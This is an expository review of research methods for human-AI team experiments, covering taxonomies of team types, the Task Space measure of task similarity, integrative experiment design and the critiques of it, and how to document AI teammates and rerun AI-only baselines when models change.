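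Shao and colleagues also changed one feature while keeping the AI the same. They compared a version of Collaborative Gym in which the person and the agent had to take turns with one in which both could act whenever they wanted. In each of two tasks, 70% of the 20 participants preferred the freer version. Either result alone could be due to chance, but the combined 28 out of 40 is unlikely to be. The comparison partly tests dependence, because taking turns makes each member wait for the other, but it also changes how quickly the team can work.

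MATRX, software for rapid experiments on human-agent teaming, lets researchers build simple grid worlds in which humans and AI agents move around, handle objects and exchange messages. Changing a team's composition can be as easy as editing a list. TU Delft's *Welcome to BW4T-Matrx*, a guide to a task in which team members find blocks and deliver them in the right order, uses an example team of two AI agents and one human.

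The guide also shows how to slow an agent down by a chosen factor, which would help researchers match its speed to a person's. In the block task, members can see only nearby blocks. Reducing everyone's viewing range equally would make teammates' reports more valuable without giving anyone a different role. However, one member could still deliver all the blocks alone, given enough time. To make joint work necessary, researchers would have to add a rule such as the one in Verhagen and colleagues' rescue mission, where the two members had to carry each victim together.

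The design of some environments fixes one of the factors. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed, Escape Room Simulation* is designed for one human who sets the goals and coordinates several agents. That suits research on how many agents a person can manage, but not a comparison of equal and unequal authority. In *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs*, El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues (2023) describe a platform that supports several AI agents, including some that learn. Learning agents make it harder to hold the AI constant, because teams tested later may get a better teammate. Unless they are studying the learning, researchers should stop the agent from learning before the first team plays, or reset it for each team.

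## What makes results from different studies comparable?

No single experiment can cover every kind of team, so researchers have to combine results from many studies. To do that, they need to know which differences between the studies could explain their different results. Often they can't tell, because there is no standard way to describe a team, a task or an AI teammate.

### Five types of team under one name

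The 54 experiments in Hughes and Habli's review were all about "human-AI teams", but the teams and tasks differed widely. In some experiments, a person checked an AI's labels for pictures of dogs, while in another, two people and an AI flew a simulated reconnaissance mission.

Hughes and Habli labelled each experiment on six characteristics from Wildman and colleagues' synthesis. Two of these, physical distance and how long the team lasts, were hard to apply to an AI in a laboratory, so they grouped the experiments by the other four: how work passes between members, whether members can swap roles, who leads, and who talks to whom. Experiments with the same four labels formed a cluster.

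The labels allow 96 combinations, but only 15 occurred, and eight of those occurred just once. Five clusters contained at least three experiments.

| Type of team | Experiments | How work passes | Roles | Leadership and communication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | Sequential | Functional | One leader, chain | An AI suggests a label for an image and a person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Intensive | Functional | Shared, star | An AI navigator works with a human pilot and photographer |
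| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | Reciprocal | Functional | One leader, chain | A person and an AI cook, and each can do only some steps |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | Reciprocal | Divisional | Shared, star | A person and an AI try to score goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Intensive | Divisional | Shared, star | Several people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

In a chain, messages pass up and down a hierarchy, while in a star anyone can talk to anyone. "Equanimity" here means members have interchangeable roles.

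Hughes and Habli argue that findings about one type of team may not apply to another. An AI assistant, for example, has almost nothing in common with a member of an equal pair. This is plausible, but they compared the experiments' designs rather than their results, so the review can't show which characteristics change the results.

Comparing the published results wouldn't easily settle this either, because the characteristics tend to occur together. The counts below come from the review's published labels.

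| Team size | Pooled | Sequential | Reciprocal | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human and one AI | 0 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Three or more members | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |

Every reciprocal team was a pair and every intensive team had at least three members, partly because "reciprocal" means a one-to-one exchange. If intensive teams did better than reciprocal ones, their size alone could explain the difference. The experiments also provide no evidence about teams with several humans and several AIs, such as HHAA.

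None of the experiments in Hughes and Habli's review used pooled interdependence, where members contribute separately. The review included only papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords. This excluded Zhao and colleagues' robot-arm study, which had a pooled condition but described its subject as human-robot teaming.

### The limits of one coder and one search

One author screened the papers and assigned all the labels, so the review has no measure of how often a second person would have agreed. Some labels required a lot of judgement. For example, a team in a short laboratory task could count as "long-term" if people would do the same work regularly in a real job.

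At least one entry is questionable. The review lists Georganta and Ulfert's study of trust as having one human and one AI, but they also studied three-member teams, and a person played the AI in all the mixed teams. Hughes and Habli excluded four other papers because their experiments involved no AI. They published their labels, so others can find and correct such problems.

The search also ended in April 2025, before several of the language-model experiments described earlier, including Yan and colleagues' study of supportive and contrarian AIs. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what researchers have studied since.

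A broader search finds many more papers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, also searched for terms such as "robot", "autonomous" and "collaboration". They started with about 6,000 papers and kept 133, published between 2007 and 2024. Two authors decided together which papers to include. But they searched mainly in human-computer interaction, so their review has different gaps, and neither set of papers represents the whole field.

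### A checklist of twelve questions

Hughes and Habli propose a checklist to make future studies easier to compare. The table applies it to an invented study in which two people and an AI play the tower defence game.

| Question | Answer for the invented study |
|---|---|
| How many humans and AIs are on the team? | Two humans and one AI |
| What is the intended application? | Emergency planning |
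| What is the team's goal? | Save the base within a fixed budget |
| What roles do the humans have? | One builds offence towers, and the other scouts and places barriers |
| What roles do the AIs have? | The AI builds support towers |
| How do humans and AIs interact? | Through a shared map and text chat |
| What is the task interdependence? | Intensive: all three agree on a layout |
| What is the role structure? | Functional |
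| What is the leadership structure? | Distributed: each member leads on their own part |
| What is the communication structure? | Star |
| Is physical distribution important? | No, everyone plays online |
| How long does the team last? | Ad hoc: one hour |

These answers put the study in the "ad hoc dependency" cluster. They would help a reader see that its results may not apply when a person checks an AI's suggestions.

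However, the twelve answers would be the same whether or not the team could win without the AI's support towers, so researchers should also report whether joint work is required or optional.

Hughes and Habli's list also has no question about which AI model the team used, what information it had or how well it performed alone. The CPS-TaskForge checklist covers who has which information, but it also leaves out the model. Hughes and Habli describe their list as a starting point and invite others to extend it.

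### Measuring how similar two tasks are

Even when studies describe their teams completely, readers still need a way to compare the tasks. Researchers have traditionally sorted tasks into types, but different schemes produce different groupings. For example, a crossword and an algebra problem are the same type under one scheme because both have correct answers, but different types under another because a crossword clue leaves more uncertainty about which words might fit.

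*The Task Space*, published in *Management Science*, describes each task by 24 numbers between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to a type. The numbers measure features such as whether the task has an objectively correct answer, how much creative thinking it needs and whether members can usefully split it into parts.

The researchers collected 102 tasks from published experiments. 121 online workers who had passed a test rated the tasks on 23 of the dimensions, and the researchers rated the last one themselves. Most of the questions were yes-or-no. Each task received about 23 ratings per dimension, and its score is the average, so a score of 0.8 on a yes-or-no question means that 80% of raters said the feature was present.

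Researchers can then calculate the distance between any two tasks. Here is an invented example with three dimensions:

| Task | Correct answer | Creativity | Can be split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower defence | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ranking survival items | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Writing an ad | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The distance between tower defence and the survival task is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.5²), or 0.52, and between tower defence and writing an ad it is √(0.7² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or 0.88. On these dimensions, a result from tower defence is a better guide to the survival task than to advertising. Whether it is a good guide depends on whether these dimensions affect the result.

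### When groups beat individuals

To test whether the measurements were useful, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,231 people. They chose 20 of the tasks, created three levels of difficulty for each, and had people work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six, for a total of 180 conditions.

One study compared each group with the same number of people working alone. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 19 of 20 tasks, but beat the best individual in only five. Depending on the condition, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

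The choice of task could therefore determine a study's conclusion. A researcher using only a task of making words from letters would have concluded that groups beat their best members, while one using only Whac-a-Mole would have concluded that groups had no advantage. Most of the mixed-team experiments described earlier used one task or a few.

The researchers then trained a statistical model on 15 tasks and used it to predict the group's score divided by the best individual's score on the other five. A ratio above 1 means the group did better than its best individual. The model's typical error was 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a model based on one of the best-known sets of task types, which predicted no better than a model that ignored the task.

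The most useful predictor of how well groups did was whether members could show that an answer was correct, followed by how much creativity the task required. Groups did better on tasks with more of either, and worse when it was unclear whether a solution would work. This helps explain why groups did well at making words but not at writing ads. Both tasks need creativity, but members can check whether a word is real more easily than they can agree on whether an ad is good.

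An error of 0.28 is still large, because a group with a predicted ratio of 1.1 could easily do worse than its best member. The test also used only five new tasks, and another five might have been easier or harder to predict. Because tasks differ in many ways at once, the experiment can't prove that having a checkable answer caused groups to do better.

Everyone in the experiment was human, so its predictions may not apply to mixed teams. The 24 dimensions describe only the task's materials and goals, so researchers would have to add team composition, role symmetry and interdependence.

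Studies of mixed teams may also need to rate tasks on a new dimension, which is how well the AI can do the task alone. Two puzzles may look equally hard to human raters, but the published answer to one of them may be in the AI's training data. Scores on this dimension would change with every new model, whereas scores on the existing dimensions should change slowly if at all.

### Testing many conditions in one programme

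The Task Space experiment uses integrative experiment design, which Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* as an alternative to testing one idea at a time. They argue that separately designed experiments differ in so many unrecorded ways that nobody can work out why their results conflict.

In this method, researchers first list every feature that might affect the result, which defines a "design space" of possible experiments. They then run experiments at many points in this space. Finally, they build a model that explains the results and test it by using it to predict the results of new experiments.

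The hard part is how quickly design spaces grow. *D* features with two values each give 2*ᴰ* possible experiments, which is 256 for eight features and more than a million for 20.

Combining the 24-cell design for mixed teams described earlier with 20 tasks, three AI models and two ways of communicating would give 24 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 2,880 cells. With 30 teams in each cell, the experiment would need 86,400 teams and cost about $3.9 million in payments to participants.

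Researchers can instead run a sample of the cells. They could choose cells at random, or start with a few and use a statistical model to pick the most informative ones to run next. Running 180 cells spread evenly across the compositions would cost about $243,000. Researchers could also put fewer teams in each cell, since the model combines information from all the cells.

A meta-analysis can only use the studies that researchers happened to run and publish. An integrative experiment could, for example, deliberately vary the division of labour across many tasks to test what Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis suggested about it.

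*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026) varied 14 features of a game in which people decide how much to contribute to a shared pot and, in some versions, can pay to punish players who contribute too little. The study covered 360 conditions and 7,100 participants. Allowing punishment improved the group's welfare by up to 43% in some conditions and reduced it by up to 44% in others, so a single experiment could have found almost any effect in that range. The researchers' models also predicted the results of new experiments better than human forecasters did.

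### Objections to the integrative approach

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* appeared with 31 commentaries, and Almaatouq and colleagues responded in *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024). A few critics denied that there was a problem. Kellen and colleagues pointed to research on human memory, where separate experiments have built up a consistent body of knowledge. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that memory researchers benefit from using the same few tasks and still struggle to explain all their findings together. Researchers who study mixed teams have much less of a shared set of tasks.

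Holleman, Dhami and colleagues argued in *Representative design* that a realistic alternative already exists, which is to sample situations that resemble the ones people face. This idea is about 70 years old. Almaatouq and colleagues agree that it suits some purposes, but say that researchers may also want to test conditions that don't exist yet. Their point seems right for mixed teams, because a sample of today's workplaces would leave out arrangements that newer AI makes possible.

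Several commentators asked who decides which features to include. Researchers might leave out features that threaten their own theories, and one missing feature could undermine the conclusions. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that the list can change. If two experiments at the same point in the design space give different results, an important feature must be missing. They also welcome a suggestion that rival researchers should agree on the list.

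A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers can use the same word for different things or measure the same thing with different instruments. Almaatouq and colleagues rightly reply that this affects ordinary experiments too, but that doesn't solve the problem. For example, a design space that mixed up the different meanings of "interdependence" would produce misleading comparisons.

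Other critics objected that the method may produce machine-learning models that predict when an effect will appear without explaining how it arises. Almaatouq and colleagues prioritize accurate predictions, even when the model is too complex to feel satisfying. A good prediction may be enough for someone choosing a team now. But a model trained on teams with today's AI may fail when a much more capable AI arrives, and researchers would then need to know why the old teams succeeded.

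Cost is also a concern, especially for smaller laboratories. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a single integrative study might cost $2 million, compared with tens of millions for a traditional programme of about 100 papers. Most of the saving is in researchers' time. However, they assume that collecting data for a typical paper costs only about $1,000. Live team experiments usually cost much more, so the saving would probably be smaller. Almaatouq and colleagues also suggest that laboratories share the software and divide the cells among themselves.

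### When the AI changes between studies

Studies of mixed teams are also hard to compare because the AI teammate may differ from one study to the next. Two laboratories can use the same task, roles and rules but get different results because one ran its experiment six months later with a newer model. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) recommends that comparisons of ways to organise human-AI work account for differences in the models' abilities, computing resources, task difficulty and what the humans contribute.

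To make this possible, researchers need to record more than the name of a product. The earlier experiments show why.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and the dates of use | Providers can change the model behind a product without changing its name |
| Settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering | In Ezaki and colleagues' all-AI runs, trips were shorter when the model could reason first |
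| The full instructions | In Yan and colleagues' study, discussions scored higher with supportive AIs than with contrarian ones |
| Tools and permissions | Ju and Aral's agent could edit ads but not submit them |
| Memory | An AI that remembers earlier games may improve while its human teammates are still beginners |
| Speed | An AI's pace affects how much it contributes |

Researchers should take particular care to describe the AI's memory, including how much of the conversation it can access, whether it retains information from earlier rounds and whether anything carries over from one team to the next.

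An AI teammate's reported speed should include both the model's response time and any delay that researchers add. An AI that answers instantly may dominate a discussion, while a slow one may contribute only after its teammates have decided.

Some software makes this easier. A single configuration file in *Pairit*, the platform for live experiments mentioned earlier, specifies an experiment's pages, random assignment, team matching, chat, AI agents and timers. Other researchers can inspect the file and use it to run the same procedure. But if a company withdraws the model named in the file, they can no longer run the procedure with the same AI teammate. Researchers who expect others to repeat their work could therefore include at least one condition with an open-weight model, which can be downloaded and kept.

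Researchers should also save every message and action with a timestamp. These records let others check what the original AI did, though not how a different model would have behaved. An AI may not follow its instructions, and Choi and colleagues found that one told to be brief may still write long messages.

### Rerunning the AI-only baseline

A new model can make an old conclusion out of date even if the original experiment was sound. Suppose an HHA team scores 70 points in the tower game while one AI running all three positions scores 55, and then a better model comes out.

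| Who plays | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| One AI running all positions | 55 | 85 |
| Two humans and an AI (HHA) | 70 | Not yet tested |
| HHA compared with the AI alone | +15 | Unknown |

The old result still shows that people added 15 points to what the old model could do, but it no longer shows that a mixed team is the best option. The gap between the old team's 70 points and the new AI's 85 doesn't measure the effect of adding people to the new AI, because the old team used the old model. A team using the new model might score 90, with people adding five points, or 80, with people subtracting five.

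Researchers should therefore start by rerunning the AI-only baseline with each new model they want to draw conclusions about. This requires no participants, so it is usually much cheaper than repeating the team experiment. It also shows whether researchers need a harder task, because no team can do noticeably better than an AI that gets a nearly perfect score alone.

If the baseline changes substantially, researchers need to test mixed teams with the new model. They can't estimate the new team's score by adding the AI's 30-point improvement to the old team's score, because people might ignore the better advice, or the new AI might be good at the same things its human teammates already did well.

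As Vaccaro and colleagues' latest meta-analysis showed, many studies don't have an AI-only baseline to rerun. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026) includes one. Some groups worked without AI to decide what a piece of software needed to do, others had AI support, and in another condition a language model did the task alone. If the researchers publish the instructions and scoring method, others can repeat the AI-only condition when a new model comes out.

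People also change as they get more used to working with AI. If a new study uses both a new model and new participants, either could explain a different result. To separate these effects, researchers can run the old and new models during the same weeks and randomly assign teams to them. The difference between those teams shows the effect of the model. If teams with the old model also score differently from teams in the original study, the participants or the procedure are the more likely cause.
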